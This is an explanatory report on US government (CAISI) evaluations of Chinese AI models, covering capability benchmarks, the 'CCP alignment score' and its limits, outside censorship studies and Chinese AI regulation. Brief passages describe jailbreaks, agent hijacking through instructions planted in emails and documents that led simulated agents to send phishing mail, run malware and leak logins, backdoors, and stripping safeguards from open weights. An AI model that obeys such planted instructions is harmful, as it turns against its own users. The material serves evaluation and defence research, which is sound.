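# US government evaluations of Chinese AI models and the treatment of model values as a security matter

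## What are these evaluations, and who ordered them?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI evaluation unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of what it calls PRC models, meaning models from developers based in the People's Republic of China. It began with DeepSeek. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) credits the company with upending stock markets by showing that Chinese models could challenge the American lead.

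Much of this work is ordinary benchmarking of how many maths problems a model solves, how many software faults it repairs, and what its answers cost. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, also warned that security flaws and censorship in DeepSeek's models might pose a risk to national security. The warning was based on findings that, compared with American models, DeepSeek's repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives more often, gave in more readily to malicious requests, and were easier for attackers to turn against their users.

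The party narratives bring the evaluations close to what AI researchers call alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the aims and values it should serve. Part of that problem is deciding whether those aims should be the developer's, the user's, the public's or a government's. Researchers ask this about any capable system, wherever its developer is based. CAISI treated it more narrowly, as a possible defect in a rival country's products, and this narrower focus came from the orders it received in the summer of 2025.

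### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Until June 2025 CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's list of the unit's past work includes pre-release tests of new models, conducted jointly with its British counterpart, draft guidance for developers on assessing and reducing risks, and the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, in San Francisco. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the Institute into CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer hold innovators back.

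The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for the new center. The center will write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. It will make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It will compare the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and track the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It will assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems. It will coordinate with other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence community. It will also represent American interests abroad by opposing burdensome foreign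 regulation and promoting US dominance of international standards.

Under the task on foreign influence, CAISI's assessments should include "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model to appear only when triggered, for example by a certain phrase or date. An American employee or an intruder at an American company could plant one, but Lutnick assigned the search for covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. The same statement does include American models in security testing, since it mentions finding "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", but the mandate reserves the suspicion of hidden intent for foreign models. This can be called adversary-origin risk, meaning the risk that people attribute to a model because a rival state could have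 shaped it or could exploit it.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the day after the announcement, saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation, and found it somewhat contradictory to hold systems to national security standards while promising that those standards would not limit innovators. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published on an advocacy group's website, included a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both readings fit the announcement, since the Institute already tested models by agreement with developers, but the language of adversaries and dominance reflected a new emphasis.

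The name has changed again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order announcing that AI had entered "a new era of Super Intelligence"; RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes the order at length. NIST now lists the unit as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its six tasks are the same, in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". All the evaluations discussed here appeared under the name CAISI.

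### The Action Plan's instruction

The House Select Committee on the CCP treated a Chinese model's censorship as a security matter before Lutnick did. Its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" for several reasons: the app sent users' data to China and created security holes, its developer seemed to have built the model with stolen American technology, and the model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law".

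Three months later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, dated 23 July 2025, responded to the concern about censorship by directing CAISI to research frontier models (the most capable ones) from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of them "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". "Alignment" here means agreement with a political line, which an evaluator can measure by asking a model questions and comparing its answers with a list of party positions. This is different from whether the model pursues its user's aims, and a model could score well on one and badly on the other.

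The instruction is in a section of the plan on free speech and American values, rather than one on security. The same section includes two domestic measures: NIST is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and federal agencies are to buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the assignment on Chinese models as a related effort. So the White House was also concerned with the politics of American models, but it addressed them through purchasing rules and had CAISI test only Chinese models for political content.

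Elsewhere the plan raises more conventional security concerns. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reports a warning that adversaries' AI may contain "backdoors" and show "other malicious behavior". The plan also gives CAISI a part in a research programme, under the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how models work internally and how to keep control of them. This programme is much closer to alignment research and is not restricted to foreign systems.

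Competition is a theme throughout the document. The introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from the think tank's staff, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The passage on models that anyone may download treats a model's values as something a country exports. In it, the White House wants America to have leading models "founded on American values", because such models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value".

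### The terms behind the tests

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. All of the Chinese models in CAISI's published evaluations are open-weight, though Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3's weights when CAISI first published its assessment of that model.

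For its evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cautions that tests through the developers' own online services might produce different results, especially for security and safeguards. The House committee's complaint that DeepSeek's app sends data to China concerns the online service. A company that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines need not send DeepSeek anything, but it still gets whatever the developer trained into the model, including any political slant.

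Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers create model-level safeguards by training the model itself to refuse. System-level safeguards are filters around the model, such as a second program that scans questions and answers for signs of weapons work. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model decides which filters to run, if any, and can also alter the weights until the model no longer refuses.

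In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get an answer the model would normally refuse, for example by presenting a request for malicious code as a scene in a novel.

In agent hijacking, the victim is the agent's user. An agent is a model with tools that let it read email, open files or run programs for a user. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent abandons its user's task to follow them. CAISI tests for this by planting hostile instructions in the invented emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office, then checking whether the agent completes the attacker's task. In the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details, all within the simulation.

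### The published evaluations

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Released | Model and developer | Capability | Cost | Adoption | Agent hijacking | Safeguards | CCP narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
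| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with UK AISI | Cyber only | No | No | No | Cyber only | No |

Capability is the only property in the table that all five releases cover. Agreement with party talking points, which the Action Plan named, appears in both 2025 releases but in none of the three from 2026, and CAISI does not explain the omission in them. The words "as appropriate" left CAISI free to test without publishing, so the omission does not prove that the testing stopped. None of the five releases reports a search for backdoors, which Lutnick had named in the mandate.

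Chinese developers have since released newer models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to The Korea Times. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* names Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model.

CAISI's method for comparing capabilities has grown more refined over the series. In the first evaluation it ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks and compared the scores. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) borrowed a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ_i, each task *j* has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is

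p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole grid of results, then converts the capabilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly fourteen times V4 Pro's.

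CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models only two months old. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, V4 Pro scored 74% against 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. A private test is harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check, though CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

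The series of evaluations does not show Chinese models falling steadily further behind in capability. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the overall level of an American model from the previous December, a gap of about six months.

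UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was narrower. Its main exercise is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the two institutes limited their conclusion to small and weakly protected systems.

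### "American vs. adversary AI"

When the first evaluation came out, Lutnick called it "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the weakness "isn't just technical. It shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's summary likewise listed performance, cost, security and adoption together as areas where DeepSeek lagged.

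It is reasonable to report these things together, because CAISI's mandate covers international competition as well as security, and a model with weak defences does more harm the more people use it. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But a higher price is not a security threat, and Lutnick's conclusion goes well beyond what CAISI tested. The only foreign models in its sample were three from DeepSeek, so the results cannot support a claim about "foreign AI" in general. NIST was more careful, writing that the shortcomings "may pose a risk". The broader interpretation still spread. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that took the results as confirmation that "PRC models are easier to subvert".

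Some of the comparisons soon changed. In September 2025 an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average, but by May 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July CAISI (2026) described GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security as "mixed", and judged it potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other open-weight Chinese models it had evaluated. If two developers under the same government can differ in this way, a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can hijack or jailbreak it.

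## How did CAISI measure agreement with Communist Party narratives, and do other tests agree?

A model's country of origin is most likely to matter in its political answers, since every developer in China works under the same censorship law. In its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions. Other testers found the same tendency using quite different methods, but they disagree widely about its size, mostly because they count different things as censorship.

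### The test, step by step

CAISI explains its method in a short section of its full DeepSeek report. NIST's public summary gives only the main result, so the number of questions, each model's rate and how CAISI ran the models come from press accounts of the full report.

The test uses 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. iHLS, a security news site, gives the same number. The questions are free-response, meaning that the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. This is closer to how people use a chatbot than a multiple-choice quiz would be, but someone then has to interpret each answer.

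CAISI asked the questions in English and Chinese, and added Spanish and Arabic for the December evaluation. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights locally. CAISI did the same for GLM-5.2 in 2026. Any slant in the answers must therefore come from the model itself. If DeepSeek also filters political questions on its website, CAISI's test would not detect it, and users of its app might meet more censorship than CAISI measured.

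CAISI judges the answers using what it calls "narrative flags". Each flag marks a party talking point that a model might repeat, and the grader checks whether the answer agrees with it. NIST describes the flagged narratives as "inaccurate and misleading", so the list should contain only party claims that CAISI considers wrong or slanted. Neither the public summaries nor the press accounts explain how CAISI chose the claims, or whether people or software graded the answers. CAISI used AI models as graders in its later tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards and may have done the same here, but this is a guess.

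The December release on Kimi K2 Thinking defines the resulting number, the "CCP alignment score", as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question from the list. The natural way to write this is

S = (100 / Q) × Σ (a_q / n_q),

where Q is the number of questions, n_q is the number of talking points flagged for question q, and a_q is the number of those that the answer agrees with. Suppose CAISI has flagged four talking points for a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and the model's answer agrees with one. That answer scores 25%, and the model's overall score is the average over all the questions.

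The short definition could also describe the percentage of all talking points pooled together, which can be a very different number. If a model agrees with both points flagged for one question and none of the eight flagged for another, averaging by question gives 50%, while pooling the ten points gives 20%.

On either reading, an answer that agrees with none of the flagged points scores zero, whether it is a frank and accurate account of the crackdown or a refusal such as "I cannot discuss this topic". CAISI presents the score as a measure of censorship, with higher numbers meaning "more censored", so unless its graders handle refusals separately, a model that refused every question would be rated completely uncensored.

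The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story from July 2025, describes a memo on an earlier US government evaluation. State and Commerce Department officials asked Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1, standard lists of questions in Chinese and English and scored the output. Outsource Accelerator's *U.S. raises concerns over ideological bias in Chinese AI models* adds that the officials graded both whether a model was willing to engage with the question and how closely its answer matched the party line. CAISI's published score, as defined, measures only agreement with the party line.

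### Four times a small number

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American reference models did, but it did not give the underlying rates in its summary. Ticong reports them for one model, DeepSeek V3.1, which agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

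These rates give a multiple of four to six in Chinese and 1.7 to 2.5 in English, depending on whether the American rate is 3% or 2%. NIST's "four times" covers all three DeepSeek models, so it can't be derived from V3.1 alone, but V3.1 shows how a large multiple can come from low rates. A multiple of four means a gap of 9 percentage points if the American rate is 3%, but 60 points if it is 20%.

If each of the 190 questions counts as one response, V3.1 repeated a flagged narrative in about 23 answers in Chinese and 9 or 10 in English, compared with about 4 to 6 for an American model. Even in Chinese, 88% of V3.1's answers repeated none of the flagged narratives.

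With numbers this small, chance matters. Treat each question as an independent yes-or-no trial. The standard error of the difference between two models' rates is then

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/190 + p₂(1 − p₂)/190].

In Chinese, where the rates were 12% and 3%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, and the 9-point gap is more than three times as large. In English, where the rates were 5% and 3%, the standard error is about 2 points, the same size as the gap. This check is rough, because both models answered the same questions and a paired comparison would be more precise. But it suggests that V3.1's slant in Chinese was real, and that 190 questions were probably too few to establish one in English.

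The sources also differ on what was counted. NIST counted narratives, while Ticong gives percentages of responses and Axios likewise reported four times as many misleading "responses". These are different quantities if one answer can repeat several narratives. Ticong is also inexact elsewhere, since she writes that DeepSeek's downloads grew by more than 1,000%, where NIST has "nearly 1,000%". Her rates are plausible and fit the headline claim, but they are second-hand.

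A model with a low average score could still have a harmful slant. A score of 12% could come from a model that leans slightly toward the party line on every topic, or from one that repeats the party line on one question in eight and answers the rest honestly. In the second case, a student who asked about an affected topic would still get the party line. NIST's summary doesn't break the results down by topic, so readers can't use it to distinguish the two cases.

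### Kimi K2 Thinking and the larger question set

In the December evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. It called the model "highly censored" in Chinese and "relatively uncensored" in the other three languages. Kimi's score in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, which CAISI described as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

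CAISI used an expanded set of questions and narrative flags to test Kimi, and it says the scores are "not directly comparable" with those in the DeepSeek report. Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% therefore don't show that Moonshot AI's model is twice as bad, or that Chinese censorship doubled in a few months.

Suppose, to use invented scores, that a model gets 12% on the original 190 questions and 40% on 100 questions that CAISI adds later. Its new score is (190 × 12 + 100 × 40) / 290, or about 22%, which is nearly double the old score even though the model hasn't changed. New flags on old questions can also move the score in either direction, since they change both the number of talking points an answer could agree with and the number it does agree with.

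CAISI avoided the problem by running five models on the new set: Kimi K2 Thinking, two versions of DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and OpenAI's GPT-5. Comparisons among them are fair because they all answered the same questions in the same four languages. The results therefore support the statement that Kimi resembled R1-0528 in Chinese, but they cannot establish a trend from September to December.

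### Refusing, leaving out and asserting

Outside testers often report much higher figures than CAISI does. Much of the difference comes from three kinds of behaviour that are all commonly called censorship: refusing to answer, answering but leaving out important facts, and asserting something false. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that models from Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax frequently do all three.

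The result depends heavily on the choice of measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tester asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and CAISI has flagged four talking points for that question.

| The model's answer | Counting refusals | Counting complete answers | CCP alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss the subject | Censored | Censored | 0% |
| Talks vaguely about stability and moves on | Not censored | Censored | 0%, unless the vague phrase is a flagged point |
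| Gives the date and place but omits the deaths | Not censored | Depends on the grader | 0% |
| Repeats one flagged claim in a long answer | Not censored | Depends on the grader | 25% |
| Describes the killings accurately | Not censored | Not censored | 0% |

The easiest approach is to count refusals. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster measured how often DeepSeek-R1 refused questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution. But this count misses cases where a model evades a question without refusing it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, therefore separates "hard" censorship, in which a model will not engage at all, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades or deflects. The study found both.

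SpeechMap.ai tests what chatbots will talk about. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), it put 50 China-sensitive questions to several Chinese models and had another AI model grade the answers for completeness, using categories that included "complete" and "evasive". DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave a satisfactory answer to one of the 50 questions, and most of its other answers were evasive.

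The same R1-0528 scored roughly 26% in Chinese on CAISI's larger question set, which implies that it did not repeat about three quarters of the party's talking points. The SpeechMap.ai result implies that 98% of its answers were inadequate. Both can be correct, because a model that dodges almost every question will fail nearly all of SpeechMap.ai's tests but will repeat a flagged claim only when it says something definite. The same model stood out under both methods. CAISI found R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and China Media Project singled it out as worse than DeepSeek's earlier releases.

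Omission is harder to measure than refusal or false assertion because the grader needs to know what a full answer would contain. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed* provides a list of correct facts for this purpose. Its researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics and collected the facts to go with them. They released 90 questions with the facts, code and transcripts. While CAISI was assessing Chinese models as a threat, these researchers wanted realistic cases of models withholding information they have learned, so that they could test methods of lie detection, a standard problem in alignment research.

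There is a good argument for measuring assertion, as CAISI did. When a model refuses, the user knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a fluent answer containing a party claim gives no such warning. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* makes a related distinction between simple reactive censorship and what Chinese officials call guidance of public opinion, which works by shaping content. Guidance is a reasonable focus for a test meant to detect foreign influence. But CAISI's label for the result, "censorship", is a problem because readers will assume that it includes refusals.

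NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audited chatbots in English and Mandarin using false claims already in circulation. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, report that five Chinese chatbots failed to provide accurate information 60% of the time when asked about false narratives promoted by Beijing. This rate is far higher than CAISI's, probably because every prompt targeted a specific falsehood and because "failed to provide accurate information" is a broader category than agreeing with a talking point.

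NewsGuard also tested ten Western models, but on only two of the ten false claims, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Nearly all contradicted both claims, with one failure by Meta's Llama. The contrast is striking, but there is no Western figure for the full list to compare with the 60%.

### Language, wording and subject

Kimi's scores in Chinese and English differ by a factor of almost four, but not every tester finds such a gap. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. DeepSeek refused most often. Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers, which were sometimes completely misleading.

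One possible explanation is that Kimi was not among the three chatbots, and developers may train their models differently. Another is that a company can put the same filter around its own chatbot in every language, whereas CAISI ran the model weights without one. Even for DeepSeek, press accounts of CAISI's results need some care. iHLS writes that the party narratives were consistent across English and Chinese, but by Ticong's figures V3.1 repeated them in both languages and more than twice as often in Chinese.

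A gap between languages also doesn't prove that a Chinese developer put it there. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Its replies in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of those in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points. Seven questions is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that a model may pick up the politics of its training text in each language, without any instruction from its developer.

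For this reason, the most informative comparison is between Chinese and American models in the same language, which CAISI's design allows. In Chinese, V3.1 scored 12%, while the American models scored 2 to 3%. This gap is much better evidence of a specifically Chinese slant than the difference between V3.1's scores in Chinese and English.

The choice of prompts can largely determine the result. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled about 10,030 English prompts that reliably trigger censorship in DeepSeek R1. These prompts are useful for studying how the censorship behaves, but they cannot show how common it is, because the researchers selected them for triggering it. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) instead started from Chinese-language news articles and turned each into an open-ended question with the names, dates and places removed. It put the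 questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Such a test would detect a general slant but miss censorship triggered only by words like "Tiananmen".

CAISI's questions concern China, which may be their most serious limit. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked models about politics in other countries. When the subject was human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities, some of the Chinese models often stopped discussing the country in question and gave China's official positions instead. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi did this in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. The country's friendliness to China, type of government and location made no difference. Across the study's top ten topics, the share of answers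 with significant party framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin.

CEPA reports a similar finding from Estonia. When asked about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

These results do not contradict Kimi's 7% in English on CAISI's test, because CEIAS counted answers that contained party messaging and CAISI counted flagged claims. But they suggest that CAISI's questions covered too narrow a range of topics. Someone who asks a Chinese model about Tibet may expect it to be unreliable and check the answer, but they have much less reason to be suspicious when they ask about minorities in Slovakia. If the concern is foreign influence on people who do not notice it, the test should include questions about countries other than China.

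### Objections to the measure

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with the refusals removed, calls CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He does not dispute that the models sometimes echo the Chinese government, but argues that a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese censorship law will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this "is not a security vulnerability". He also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody can reproduce, compared DeepSeek with no other open models, and did not test American models for American bias.

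CAISI's reference group included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, so the complaint about open models is wrong as stated. Hartford is right, though, that the group left out well-known alternatives such as Llama and Mistral.

His complaint about private benchmarks is stronger for political questions than for programming tests, because people are far more likely to disagree about what counts as a misleading account of Taiwan's history than about whether a piece of software works. Outsiders can judge CAISI's score only if they can read the list of flagged narratives and see how the graders applied it. Although neither had a government laboratory's backing, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed* and Webster both published their questions, which makes their results easier to trust.

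NIST partly addresses the question of perspective versus vulnerability by saying that it counted narratives which were "inaccurate and misleading". A false statement about how many people died is an error, whatever the speaker's point of view. Other cases are harder to classify, such as the statement that Taiwan is part of China, which Lin and Sadeghi include among their examples of false claims. A model that denies Taiwan has its own elected president is factually wrong, but whether Taiwan ought to count as part of China is a dispute over sovereignty. A score that mixes the two kinds of claim measures partly how often a model is wrong and partly how often it takes Beijing's side. CAISI could report factual errors and contested positions separately.

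The objection about American bias is harder to answer. CAISI also tested American models, but its questions were about party narratives, so an American model could do well and still have a bias of its own. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. Its researchers wrote 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the party and paired each with a Western event of similar structure, matching Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings of 1970 and the treatment of Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. They wrote the prompts at four levels of intensity, from neutral to provocative, so that a model's reaction to hostile wording would not be mistaken for political censorship.

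For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese subject and answered the Western one. This is good evidence that the models are not simply cautious about every painful historical episode. A single model was enough for a pair to count, so the result does not mean that the models censor 91% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 prompts neutrally. But Americans discuss Kent State and the internment openly, so these subjects are an easy test of an American model. A harder test would use claims that the US government promotes and others contest, flag the misleading ones in the same way, and score American and Chinese models on both lists.

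## How do state positions get into a model, and do they stay there?

A model can pick up a pro-Beijing slant from the text it first learns from, or from the later training that shapes its answers. A company can also put a political filter around the finished model. Chinese law affects all three when the company serves the Chinese public. But much of the initial text comes from the open web, which American developers also use, so a slant alone does not show that anyone put it there on purpose.

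### What Chinese regulators require

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of public virtues. They must keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. The same clause covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it to the authorities and take steps such as retraining the model, so complying with the law can change the model's weights as well as the website around them. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the state.

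These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research bodies that develop generative AI without offering it there. A Chinese company could therefore train a separate model for foreigners with fewer political limits, but it would have to pay for the extra training. *Guided Intelligence*, written by China Media Project researchers with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, finds that most of the models Chinese government bodies promote abroad are models that companies filed for domestic use, or adapted versions of them.

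National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) gives developers more detailed instructions. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must assess the source and reject it if more than 5% of its text is "illegal and unhealthy information". The developer may not train on anything that China's internet rules block, and must filter the rest with keywords, classification software and manual spot checks. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's answers as a main measure of quality. If problems appear after launch, it must correct them with further training on targeted examples. It also needs a large stock of test material.

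| Test material | Minimum size | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive keywords | 10,000 | At least 17 of the 31 listed safety risks |
| Questions for checking the model's answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 17 of the risks |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | China's political system, image, culture, ethnic groups and history, among other subjects |

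Because models must answer some questions, blanket refusal is a poor way to comply. A developer has to train its model to discuss China's political system and "heroic martyrs" without producing anything prohibited, which gives the developer a reason to build a model that answers fluently and keeps to approved positions.

The committee issued a newer version of the standard in May 2025. *Guided Intelligence* reprints sample test questions that the committee appears to have written, which show that it interprets risk broadly. A question about using social media to promote democracy in Taiwan is listed under separatism. The only question about biological weapons is about accusing a country, without evidence, of developing them. China Media Project's researchers acknowledge that companies almost certainly have their own tests, which do not strictly follow this list, and the regulator does not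 publish its full criteria.

Chinese officials class all of this as *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. Under the 2024 standard, providers should also watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Several of these are common concerns in alignment research, and they appear in the same document and under the same heading as political obedience.

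State testers use the same broad category. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, evaluates Chinese models and issues certificates. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes a test that CAICT ran with the financial technology company Ant Group. They examined the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers, found "sensitive categories" in 6% of cases, and called this a "new type of content security risk". ChinAI does not list the categories, so some of the 6% may not be political. CAICT also does more conventional security work. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), placing nine at medium risk and two at high risk.

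CAICT and CAISI may therefore have objected to R1 for opposite reasons. CAISI found too many party claims in R1's answers, while CAICT probably worried that the model's reasoning contained material a compliant answer would leave out.

The rules leave little doubt that Chinese models have political limits by design. They are weaker evidence of a plan to influence foreigners, because they apply to services for the mainland public. *Guided Intelligence* argues that party leaders also want to influence foreigners, and cites a Fudan University professor who recommended using AI to give foreign audiences tailored answers, in a journal under the party's Propaganda Department. The recommendation shows interest within the party, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot AI acted on it. Where the slant comes from these rules, a model's origin is a good guide to whether it is slanted, though whether its developer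 serves the Chinese public is a more precise one.

### Later training and app filters

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. They then train the base model on examples of good answers and reward the answers they prefer, which produces the instruct model that people talk to.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers evidence that something in training affects Chinese politics differently from other subjects. The researchers compared the activations of the base and instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They trained the base version on harmless material to reproduce the instruct version's activations. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on sensitive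 Chinese politics, where the mismatch was the largest of any topic group. For an older DeepSeek base model, the same topics ranked in the top 5% by mismatch.

The simplest explanation for the Qwen result is that Alibaba's later training changed how the model handles these topics in particular. The researchers call the behaviour "deliberately installed", but caution that the experiment supports a narrower claim than one about intent. The narrower reading is better, because no one can tell from activations who chose the training examples or why.

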